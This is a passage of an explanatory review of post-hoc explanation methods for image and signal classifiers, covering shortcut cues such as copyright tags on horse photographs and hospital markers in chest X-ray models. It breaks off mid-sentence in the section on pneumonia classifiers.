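# What post-hoc explanation of deployed classifiers has actually uncovered

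## What explaining a working classifier means

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a score for each class. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort chest X-rays into probably healthy and probably ill. Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled. They usually judge it by how often it is right on a held-out test, which is a random part of the same labelled data that they kept out of training. Post-hoc explanation is any method used on a trained model to show what its outputs depend on. People use it largely because a classifier can do very well on the held-out test while relying on something irrelevant to the task.

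In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it labelled 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. When they explained individual predictions, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were atheism posts. On 819 web pages about each subject, accuracy fell to 57.3%, against 50% for guessing. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

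Nobody was using that classifier. The same is true of many of the famous cases. The models were benchmark entries, copies that researchers trained for a study, or, in one instance, a model that the experimenters had made faulty on purpose. These cases are good evidence that explanation can expose a bad cue, but much weaker evidence about what it does for models used on customers or patients.

### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

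A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Suppose a company trains a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A sees mostly pneumonia patients, and its technicians place a metal marker in the corner of every image. Hospital B sees mostly healthy people and uses no marker. Training might produce a "marker rule", which reports pneumonia whenever the marker is present, or a "lung rule", which depends on the lungs and is right nine times in ten for every kind of patient. The company tests the classifier on 1,000 held-out scans from hospitals A and B. It could also have tested on 1,000 scans from a third hospital, where half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones have a marker in their scans.

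| Scans | Held-out: number | Marker rule right | Lung rule right | Third hospital: number | Marker rule right | Lung rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, pneumonia | 450 | 450 | 405 | 250 | 250 | 225 |
| Marker, healthy | 50 | 0 | 45 | 250 | 0 | 225 |
| No marker, pneumonia | 50 | 0 | 45 | 250 | 0 | 225 |
| No marker, healthy | 450 | 450 | 405 | 250 | 250 | 225 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 1,000 | 500 | 900 |

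Both rules score exactly 90% on the held-out test. An external test, which uses data from a source that supplied no training data, distinguishes the two rules, and the third hospital provides one. Medical papers often report the AUC instead of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Switching to the AUC would not have helped the company, because the marker rule has an AUC of 0.90 on the held-out test, compared with 0.5 at the third hospital.

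The held-out data do contain evidence against the marker rule, which gets all 100 scans in the two middle rows wrong. But finding it requires sorting the scans by marker, which nobody would do without already suspecting the marker. Real data can lack even this evidence. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined a group of COVID-19 classifiers whose developers had taken all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. With data like that, the middle rows are empty, so even an examiner who suspected the shortcut would have no scans to test it on.

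In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its image, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. A network could solve this task using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. Testing on images with the same layout can't distinguish these rules. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the class.

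Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes tests on data from the same source but fails on systematically different data. This definition relies a little too much on external tests, which can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in both of their datasets. If COVID-19 were more common in one sex everywhere, a classifier could use sex as a stand-in for disease and keep part of its score in a new hospital. Defining a shortcut by the cue it uses, rather than by its failure, includes cases like this.

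Much of the literature names the problem after Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's small involuntary movements. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the horse's name to classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Other labels for much the same problem include "spurious correlation" and "simplicity bias". Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers mostly cite work that uses their own vocabulary. Anyone looking for earlier cases therefore has to search under all of these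 names.

### The main kinds of explanation

A heat map scores each part of one input by its contribution to one prediction. On a photograph, it highlights regions to show the examiner where the prediction came from. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used in the best-known horse-photograph case, is one of many ways to compute the scores. The examiner learns little more than location, however. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two maps of the same dog photograph, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A heat map also covers only one picture, so a person has to examine many before concluding anything about a whole class.

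A surrogate model is a simple readable model, such as a small decision tree, that someone fits to imitate a complex one. The examiner's question becomes: what simple rule would give the same answers? LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, builds a surrogate around a single prediction. The program deletes random words from a post, records the classifier's score for each damaged copy, and fits a short list of weighted words to those scores. In symbols, it chooses the simple model g that minimises

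L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, L measures how badly g reproduces f's scores on the altered copies, π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The categories overlap here, since one could just as well colour the weighted words in the text and call the result a heat map.

Counterfactual images instead show what would have to change for the classifier to give another answer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) set out the general form of such an explanation, which states that the output would have been different if certain values had been different and everything else the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. A counterfactual image is a copy of the input altered just enough to move the classifier to another class. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) see a particular use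 for these copies in medicine, where the relevant information is often texture or structure. Highlighting a patch of lung shows that the patch affected the classification, but an altered copy can show that it did so because it was cloudy.

Concept scores test the influence of a concept that the examiner chooses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ask how much stripes matter to the class "zebra". They run pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, and find the direction in its internal activity that separates the two sets. For each zebra picture, they then check whether a small push in that direction raises the zebra score. The concept score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it does. *α-TCAV* (2026) interprets values near 1 as a mostly positive influence, values near 0 as a mostly negative one,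 and 0.5 as neutral. A meaningless set of pictures also yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5. The drawback for finding shortcuts is that the examiner has to think of the hospital marker before testing for it.

The last family goes back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask what would happen to a prediction if a given training example had been absent. Retraining the model once for every example would take far too long, so they estimate the answer. Removing training example z changes the loss on a test case (the measure of how wrong the model is there) by roughly

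(1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where n is the number of training examples, ∇L(test) and ∇L(z) are the gradients of the loss on the two examples with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that the model would do worse on the test case without z, so z was helping. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang removed the 500 most influential examples one at a time and retrained, and the real changes closely matched the estimates. An examiner who ranks training examples this way and finds the same watermark on all the top ones has a strong hint.

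*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sorts the field by whether methods attribute an output to input features, training data, or internal components such as single neurons and layers. Work on internal components matters most for large language models.

### Explaining a model and building a readable one

None of these methods simplifies the classifier itself, which is where Rudin's objection to them starts. An explanation in her sense is a second model, and it cannot match the first perfectly, because if it did, people could use it instead of the first. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%. Even a surrogate that agrees almost perfectly may rely on different features. In her example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in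 her data. A surrogate could reproduce those predictions quite accurately with a rule about race that the original never used. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants developers to build models that people can read directly, and she argues that with structured, meaningful data this often reduces accuracy little or not at all.

The argument is strong as advice to someone about to train a model, but it is less useful to someone who already has one. Kim and colleagues point out that switching to a readable model can be expensive for the owner of a system that works well. Choosing a readable model may be getting easier. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model with named concepts built into its computation. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models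 that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They claim only that certain kinds of attribution hold by design, not that people can understand the whole model. An auditor, however, usually receives a finished model and has to work with it.

### Four questions to ask of every case

It is possible to accept everything in a report about a faulty classifier and still not know how much the explanation contributed. Four questions help to sort this out:

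1. Was the model in service, a replica of a published model, or a benchmark model?
2. Did the explanation find the cue first, or did it only illustrate a problem that people already knew about?
3. Did an intervention test confirm the finding?
4. Did anyone change a deployment decision because of it?

A model is in service when customers, patients or staff use it. It is unclear whether the COVID-19 classifiers were in service. DeGrave and colleagues examined replicas, which they trained in the manner of the published models. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, reported evidence that one of the originals, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but could not say whether anyone used it on patients or only for research. DeGrave guessed that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent". The evidence of use is clearer for skin-cancer classifiers.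 According to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), researchers there and at Stanford used counterfactual images to examine five of them, including two smartphone apps aimed at consumers.

The order of discovery matters because explanation often gets credit for finding a fault that another test exposed. DeGrave and colleagues were suspicious from the start because of how the developers had assembled their data, and their external test then showed that the replicas lost half of their predictive performance. The heat maps came afterwards. They highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, among other things, which helped explain a fault that the external test had already detected but could not explain.

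The well-known wolf classifier doesn't count as a discovery, because Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. So explanations help people notice a cue that someone planted. The wolf classifier is still a fair example of a shortcut, and Delzer and Bender list it as a popular one alongside the horse photographs.

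An intervention test means adding, removing or swapping the suspected cue and measuring how the output changes. It is necessary because a cue can score high in an explanation without causing the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference data. These associations are causal effects only under assumptions that people rarely state and that hold even more rarely. DeGrave and colleagues ran an intervention test by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect.

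A deployment decision is a decision to release, restrict, retrain, replace or withdraw a model. The Allen School's account of the COVID-19 work doesn't name any hospital that made one. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a similar choice, but in an experiment rather than with a product. They recruited people online who had no machine-learning expertise, 100 for each method of explanation, and showed them explanations from the original newsgroup classifier and the cleaned one. Participants had to pick the classifier that would do better in the real world, and they did this well with every method. Unlike people making a deployment decision, they had only two options and no launch date or customers to consider.

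## Heat maps and the copyright tag on horse photographs

The best-known shortcut in this literature is a small copyright tag in the corner of some photographs of horses. Researchers found it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which makes heat maps by dividing a classifier's output score among the pixels of the image. A single class may have hundreds of heat maps, so much of the later work is about the labour of examining them.

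### Dividing a score among the pixels

A neural network computes its score in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values that reach it by weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output score. It gives each neuron in the last layer a share of the score, called its relevance, in proportion to what it contributed. It then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, and continues down to the pixels.

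Suppose neuron i contributes z_ij to neuron j, which is its activity times the weight of the connection, and neuron j has relevance R_j. Then neuron i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

For each neuron j, the fractions add up to 1, so relevance neither appears nor disappears between layers. The scores of all the pixels p therefore add up to the classifier's output f(x):

Σ_p R_p = f(x)

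This is the conservation property. For example, a tiny horse detector might have two inputs, one for a patch that shows the horse and one for a patch that shows the tag, both with the value 1. The first of its two neurons has a weight of 3 on the horse and 1 on the tag, and the second has 1 on the horse and 3 on the tag, so each has an activity of 4. The output adds 0.5 times the first neuron's activity to 2 times the second's, for a score of 2 + 8 = 10.

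| | Relevance | Passed to horse patch | Passed to tag patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 2 | 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 | 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 |
| Second neuron | 8 | 1/4 × 8 = 2 | 3/4 × 8 = 6 |
| Total | 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The heat map would colour the tag almost twice as strongly as the horse. Blanking out the tag would also lower the score by exactly 6.5, because this network only multiplies and adds. Real networks also have thresholds below which a neuron outputs zero, so the relevance of a patch can differ a lot from how much the score drops when the patch is removed. A 2026 watermark experiment, discussed under "Missed shortcuts and false alarms", casts further doubt on what such maps show.

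Contributions of opposite sign cause another difficulty. If two inputs contribute 5.0 and −4.9 to a neuron, the total is 0.1, and the formula gives them 50 and −49 times the neuron's relevance. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the denominator, but then relevance is no longer exactly conserved. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), who first reported the horse tag in *Analyzing Classifiers*, accepted this inexactness. They checked the resulting maps by scrambling patches of each image with noise, starting with the most relevant. The classifier's score fell faster than when they scrambled patches in random order, so the maps did contain information about which parts of the image affected the score.

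### The tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Its 20 classes include horses, boats, cars and aeroplanes. Bach and colleagues used it to compare a Fisher-vector classifier with a deep neural network. The Fisher-vector classifier, an older design, summarises the texture of many small patches and computes a weighted sum from the summary. The neural network was trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL photographs.

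The network had a much higher average precision overall, at 72.12% against 59.99% for the other classifier. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above all other pictures. On horses, the two nearly tied, at 81.60% and 80.45%, so by this measure they seemed about equally good at recognising a horse.

In the heat maps, the network's relevance lay on the horse. On one photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance lay almost entirely in the bottom left corner, where a close look revealed the copyright tag. Its average heat map over many horse photographs was also strong in that corner. When Bach and colleagues erased the tag, the Fisher-vector heat map changed completely, but the network's hardly changed. Later papers cite this work as Lapuschkin et al. (2016), after its conference version.

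Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the more famous test in 2019. They reported that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and that these came from a single horse-themed picture site. When they erased the tag from one of these photographs, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer detected a horse. The classifier is a set of 20 separate yes-or-no detectors, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow switched the horse detector from no to yes. Erasing the tag from horse pictures barely changed the deep network's answer.

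Adding the tag to a car photograph is more convincing evidence than erasing it from a horse photograph. Erasing part of a photograph might confuse a classifier for some unrelated reason, but it is hard to see why adding a patch of small print would make it label a car as a horse unless it had learned to associate the print with horses. Both edits were demonstrated on individual pictures, so for evidence across the test set, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared horse photographs with and without the tag. The Fisher-vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

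Heat maps revealed the copyright tag before anyone had reported it, although the photographs had been in wide use for almost a decade. Lapuschkin and colleagues think that people would probably still not know about the tag without heat maps. That may be slightly too strong, since they also concede that a very attentive person could have spotted it in the photographs. But the classifier was a benchmark model that the researchers had trained with a public toolkit, so there was no deployment decision for the finding to change.

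Only the Fisher-vector classifier learned the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this to its design, which divides each image into regions and keeps separate statistics for each, making it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same corner. The network had already been trained on ImageNet images of many animals, including zebras and sorrel horses, and could reuse what it had learned from them.

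The Fisher-vector classifier similarly recognised boats by the water underneath them. It labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", with strong evidence against "boat". Whether water counts as a shortcut depends on what the classifier is used for. Relying on it might never cause a noticeable problem when sorting holiday pictures, but the errors would be obvious immediately at a shipyard with boats in dry dock.

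### Grouping heat maps

About four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have had other ways of recognising a horse. Finding them by hand would mean studying every heat map in the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heat maps into groups so that a person can look at a few from each:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture in the class.
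2. Shrink the maps to the same small grid, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. In a class of n pictures, each map gets links to its log n nearest neighbours.
4. Work out from the links how many separate groups there are.
5. Have a person inspect examples from the groups.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W. An entry of W is 1 if two maps have a link and 0 otherwise, and D lists the number of links of each map along its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups that have no links between them. Four completely separate groups, for instance, give exactly four zeros. Real groups usually have some stray links, so the examiner looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump. (In practice, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which lets them compare classes of different sizes.)

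SpRAy found four ways in which the Fisher-vector classifier recognised horses. One group of heat maps highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping scene. The remaining two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The tag probably produced two groups because SpRAy compares where the relevance lies, and the corner of an upright photograph falls in a different part of the grid from the corner of a wide one. Grouping the photographs instead of the heat maps did not isolate the tag, because the photographs fell into groups by scene and colour.

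The researchers already knew about the tag, so the horse result is only a check that the method works. Their new finding was about the deep network, which had looked sound on horses. This network accepts only square images, so the researchers had shrunk wide photographs and filled the strips above and below by repeating the border pixels. When the photograph showed an aeroplane in flight, this usually added two plain strips of blue. SpRAy picked out a small group of aeroplane pictures whose relevance lay on this padding.

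Lapuschkin and colleagues had previously checked heat maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. Studying the original photographs would not have revealed it either, because they did not contain the padding. An examiner who receives only a dataset and a model can easily overlook cues that the developers' software adds to the data before it reaches the model.

To confirm the finding, they replaced the copied border pixels with other padding or cropped the photograph to a square. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score of aeroplane pictures, with random noise lowering it most and sky-blue padding least. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain padding of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score and noise lowered it. The effect was larger when the padding was at the top and bottom than at the sides, which fits photographs taken by pointing a camera at the sky.

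These figures measure changes in scores, not how many pictures the network got wrong because of the padding. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera watching an empty sky might report many aeroplanes that are not there, but this is a prediction. They also found that the network relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, with the padding as a secondary cue.

### The same search on ImageNet

Reading eigenvalues by hand is feasible for 20 classes, but the standard ImageNet benchmark has 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) automated the choice of which classes to inspect. For each class, they grouped the heat maps in several ways and measured how far apart the groups were compared with the spread inside each group. They averaged these measurements to get the class's separability score. People then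 inspect the highest-scoring classes first.

They applied this to VGG16, a widely used image network, and found a number of suspicious cues:

- a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks
- the heads of shop mannequins in pictures of stoles
- two watermarks on pictures of cartons, one of them in Chinese characters
- a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes
- computer-drawn laptop lids, all from the same angle on a white background
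- bare male torsos in pictures of swimming trunks

Anders and colleagues measured the effect of some of these cues by pasting them onto every test picture in a subset of 100 classes. The garbage-truck watermark barely affected accuracy, even though it had stood out clearly in the heat maps. The smaller carton watermark also had only a weak effect, possibly because the training procedure had often cropped it out. The Chinese characters had a larger effect, and further training designed to make the network ignore them clearly improved its accuracy on pictures that contained them.

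The largest effect came from the cutting lines of jigsaw puzzles. Accuracy collapsed when Anders and colleagues drew these lines over every picture. Whether this is a shortcut is debatable, because the lines are what distinguishes a jigsaw puzzle from an ordinary picture, and the researchers note that in many of the photographs nothing else identifies the class. Of the cues in the experiment, the lines are the easiest to defend as legitimate, and a heat map could not have settled whether the classifier was right to use them.

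The ranking is a good guide to which classes to examine first, but a low score does not mean a class is free of suspicious cues. Anders and colleagues checked 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a high score was a strong sign that they would find a suspicious cue. In the other two sets, the score predicted such cues about as well as chance, and even the lowest-scoring classes contained a few. These results also depend on the researchers' own judgement of what looked suspicious.

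An experiment with planted cues shows how SpRAy can fail. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, and for each network they coloured a fifth of the training examples of one digit. They then coloured every test digit to see whether the network would mistake it for the digit coloured in training. SpRAy exposed most of the networks that had learned the colour. It missed the network trained on coloured 8s, whose heat maps did not separate into distinct groups even though it had a fairly strong tendency to call coloured digits "8". For the network trained on coloured 1s, the heat maps separated clearly, but the colour caused comparatively little confusion.

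Even when SpRAy forms a group around a shortcut, it may not rank that group as the most distinct. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of the trunks, and the male torsos came third out of 32 groups. The torsos also separated best in the network's activity at an intermediate layer. An examiner who grouped only the pixel-level heat maps, or looked only at the top group, could have missed them.

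A more basic limitation is that SpRAy compares pictures within a class, so it works best when only some of them contain the cue. If every horse photograph had carried the tag in the same corner, the heat maps might all have looked alike and formed one unremarkable group. A watermark that moves from picture to picture may never form a group, because the method compares positions.

A method that takes less work skips heat maps and looks for pictures that produce unusual activity inside the network. This works for backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker plants in the training data along with false labels. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on training pictures from other classes and relabelled them "airplane". An existing outlier test found those pictures perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. They then put the same patch on a quarter of the genuine aeroplane pictures, so that it became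 an ordinary shortcut. The AUC fell to about 0.5 because the patched pictures still showed aeroplanes and so didn't stand out.

SpRAy therefore reduces the labour but does not remove it. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the analysis takes seconds. That may be true of the grouping, but someone who knows the subject well enough to judge which cues are legitimate still has to look at the groups.

### Models trained without labels

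Many developers now build image classifiers by training a small classifier on top of a large model that has already learned from unlabelled or captioned images. If the large model relies on a poor cue, every classifier built on it may inherit the problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, reports a search for such cues.

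A model without classes places similar images close together but has no "horse" score to divide among the pixels, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained similarity instead. They used an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that divides the similarity score of two images among pairs of features, one from each image. The result shows which part of the first image the model matched with which part of the second.

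Their medical example used PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images. To imitate the early months of the pandemic, they combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from a newer COVID-19 collection, and trained a classifier on top of PubMedCLIP. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified all the older X-rays correctly, but its accuracy on the newer collection was only 75.2%, where it misclassified 40% of the scans from patients without COVID-19 as COVID-19.

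The explanations showed that PubMedCLIP matched pairs of COVID-19 scans by the writing on them. This would explain the false positives if scans with and without COVID-19 in the newer collection had similar writing. But 40% is the error rate for the whole group, so we can't tell from it how many of the errors the writing caused. Sorting the results by source would also have exposed the weak group, but only if the examiner knew the sources, while the explanations required neither the sources nor a diagnosis.

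Kauffmann and colleagues then tested three general-purpose models that anyone can download: CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learned from images alone. On pairs of garbage-truck pictures, CLIP matched a logo in the corner, while the other two matched the trucks. On pictures of fish, all three responded to the people in the picture and ignored the fish. The researchers built classifiers for 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish on top of these models, then changed the test pictures so that the cue no longer gave away the answer. They ran a similar test on a detector of manufacturing defects:

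| Model and task | Cue | Change to the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | Logo | Logo on every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, fish | People | Only pictures with people, classes rebalanced | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, fish | People | Only pictures with people, classes rebalanced | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Defect detector | Very fine detail | Smoother method of resizing | F1 0.92 | F1 0.80 |

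The first three rows give accuracy. F1 combines the share of defects the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, with 1 as a perfect score. A model trained with labels was generally more stable on the truck and fish tests, which suggests that the altered pictures were not simply harder for every model.

The truck result contrasts with that of Anders and colleagues, whose garbage-truck watermark hardly affected VGG16. The two tests differ in several ways, but it seems the same sort of mark can affect one model and not another trained differently. Kauffmann and colleagues think the training method is a large part of the reason. Text and faces often help to match a picture to its caption, so CLIP learns to detect them. An examiner who has cleared one model can't assume that another is safe on the same pictures.

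The defect detector's flaw matters most in practice. The detector compares a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless examples and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but also scattered parts of the background. The researchers broke the explanation down by fineness of detail and found that the background part came mainly from very fine detail. So they switched to resizing software that smooths such detail away. This improved the pictures but raised the share of defects that the detector missed from 4% to 26%. A factory could make the same change in a routine software update, though this test was a simulation on a public benchmark and no factory was using the detector.

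PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also did noticeably worse after the change. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every detector it covered relied on the wrong features in at least some cases, each in its own way. The researchers compared heat maps with outlines of the actual defects. Someone has to draw the outlines for this check, but nobody has to guess the cue in advance.

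Explaining similarity also creates more material to inspect. The 535 X-rays in the newer collection form 142,845 pairs. Nobody will look at them all, so the examiner has to choose which to study, much as Bach and colleagues had to choose among horse photographs.

### Explanations in terms of a dictionary

The defect detector shows that the kind of cue a classifier uses can be more informative than the cue's location. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) pursues this idea with a dictionary of simple patterns, such as pen strokes or waveforms. The method rewrites each input as a sum of a few dictionary patterns, plus a remainder so that nothing is lost, and then divides the classifier's score among the patterns.

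They report no new shortcut in an existing benchmark. In their shortcut experiment, they planted watermarks on handwritten sixes and used the dictionary to remove them. They also gave the method the watermarks' locations, so the experiment tests removal and provides little evidence about whether the method can discover shortcuts.

Their heart-recording example comes closer to a real discovery. They trained a network to classify the main spike of a heartbeat as narrow (at most 85 milliseconds) or wide (at least 105), leaving out the cases in between. A wide spike can indicate heart disease. The network was right 95.03% of the time. An ordinary heat map highlighted the tall parts of the signal, where the spikes are, but gave little idea of how the network distinguished narrow spikes from wide ones. The dictionary explanation suggested that the network mainly detected wide spikes and classified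 the rest as narrow.

If that was right, a poor recording should push the network towards the healthier answer. Schnake and colleagues added noise to the recordings, and moderate noise did shift the network towards "narrow", but very strong noise reversed the effect. The network uses the right evidence, so this weakness is not a shortcut, but it would matter in a wearable monitor, where movement often disturbs the signal. The researchers had trained the network for the study, and they used the explanation to make their prediction before they ran the test.

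The laborious part of this method is building the dictionary. The heartbeat dictionary contained 300,000 waveforms, and its design drew on earlier work about the shape of heart signals. The method also needs inputs of a fixed size, and Schnake and colleagues expect the number of patterns to grow exponentially with input size, so large photographs are difficult for now.

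## Hospital markers in chest X-ray models

When radiology technicians take a chest X-ray, they often place a small metal token in the corner of the picture to show which side of the patient is which. The tokens differ between hospitals, so they can show which hospital took the picture. One study found that pneumonia classifiers exploit differences between hospitals. The first evidence came from test scores. The researchers also drew heat maps, but these explained a different network, which they had trained to recognise hospitals. A popular retelling mistakenly says the heat maps showed a pneumonia classifier relying on the token instead of the lungs.

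### The pneumonia classifier

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center (the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. They rebuilt CheXNet, a well-known research classifier, and trained one copy on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept the Indiana images for external testing. This was a simulation of pneumonia screening, and none of the classifiers was in service. Their AUCs were:

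| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the classifier trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two separately, about the same as the classifiers trained on one hospital. So it was no better at telling apart two patients in the same hospital, and its advantage came from comparing patients in different hospitals. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a classifier gains a lot by ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. These separate scores are more informative than the result people usually quote from the same row, the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana.

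The drop reflects an inflated internal score and doesn't mean that combining the data made the classifier worse. In Indiana, the combined classifier scored higher than the other two, although there were only 39 pneumonia cases there and the difference could easily be chance.

After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a baseline that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. It had an AUC of 0.861 on the mixture. The hospital shares in the full data imply a similar figure. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia but only 20.1% of those without it. If one X-ray of each kind is drawn at random, the pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH in 73.1% of pairs, and the baseline ranks these correctly. In 25.2% of pairs, both come from the same hospital, which is a tie and counts half. The expected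 AUC is therefore about 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857.

The pneumonia rates differed partly because most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports was also more liberal, counting pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

### The network that recognised hospitals

The combined classifier could use the hospital in its predictions only if the hospital could be identified from the images. Zech and colleagues tested this by training a separate network to do so. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images.

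The researchers drew heat maps only after this, for the hospital-recognising network. They divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and checked which regions were enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. On average, 35.7 of the 49 were enough, and no image had fewer than 21. The metal token was especially influential, but it stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average over the whole image, because so much of each image pointed to NIH.

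The token was therefore one of many clues to the hospital. Zech and colleagues do not report testing whether removing or swapping it changed the pneumonia classifier's output. They say only that models "can leverage" such features when they correlate with disease. DeGrave and colleagues simplify this, citing the study as finding that models can learn to detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays. A developer who relied on that summary to fix such a classifier might erase only the tokens, and the classifier could still identify the hospital from most of the image.

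Using data from a single hospital wouldn't have solved the problem either. Another network identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai were taken in an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned why the network could do this only when they inspected the images by eye. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text.

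### Changing the pneumonia rates

The strongest evidence that pneumonia classifiers used the hospital came from an experiment on the training data. Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Every group had the same overall pneumonia rate, 5%, but they changed how the cases were split between the hospitals. They then trained a new classifier on each group:

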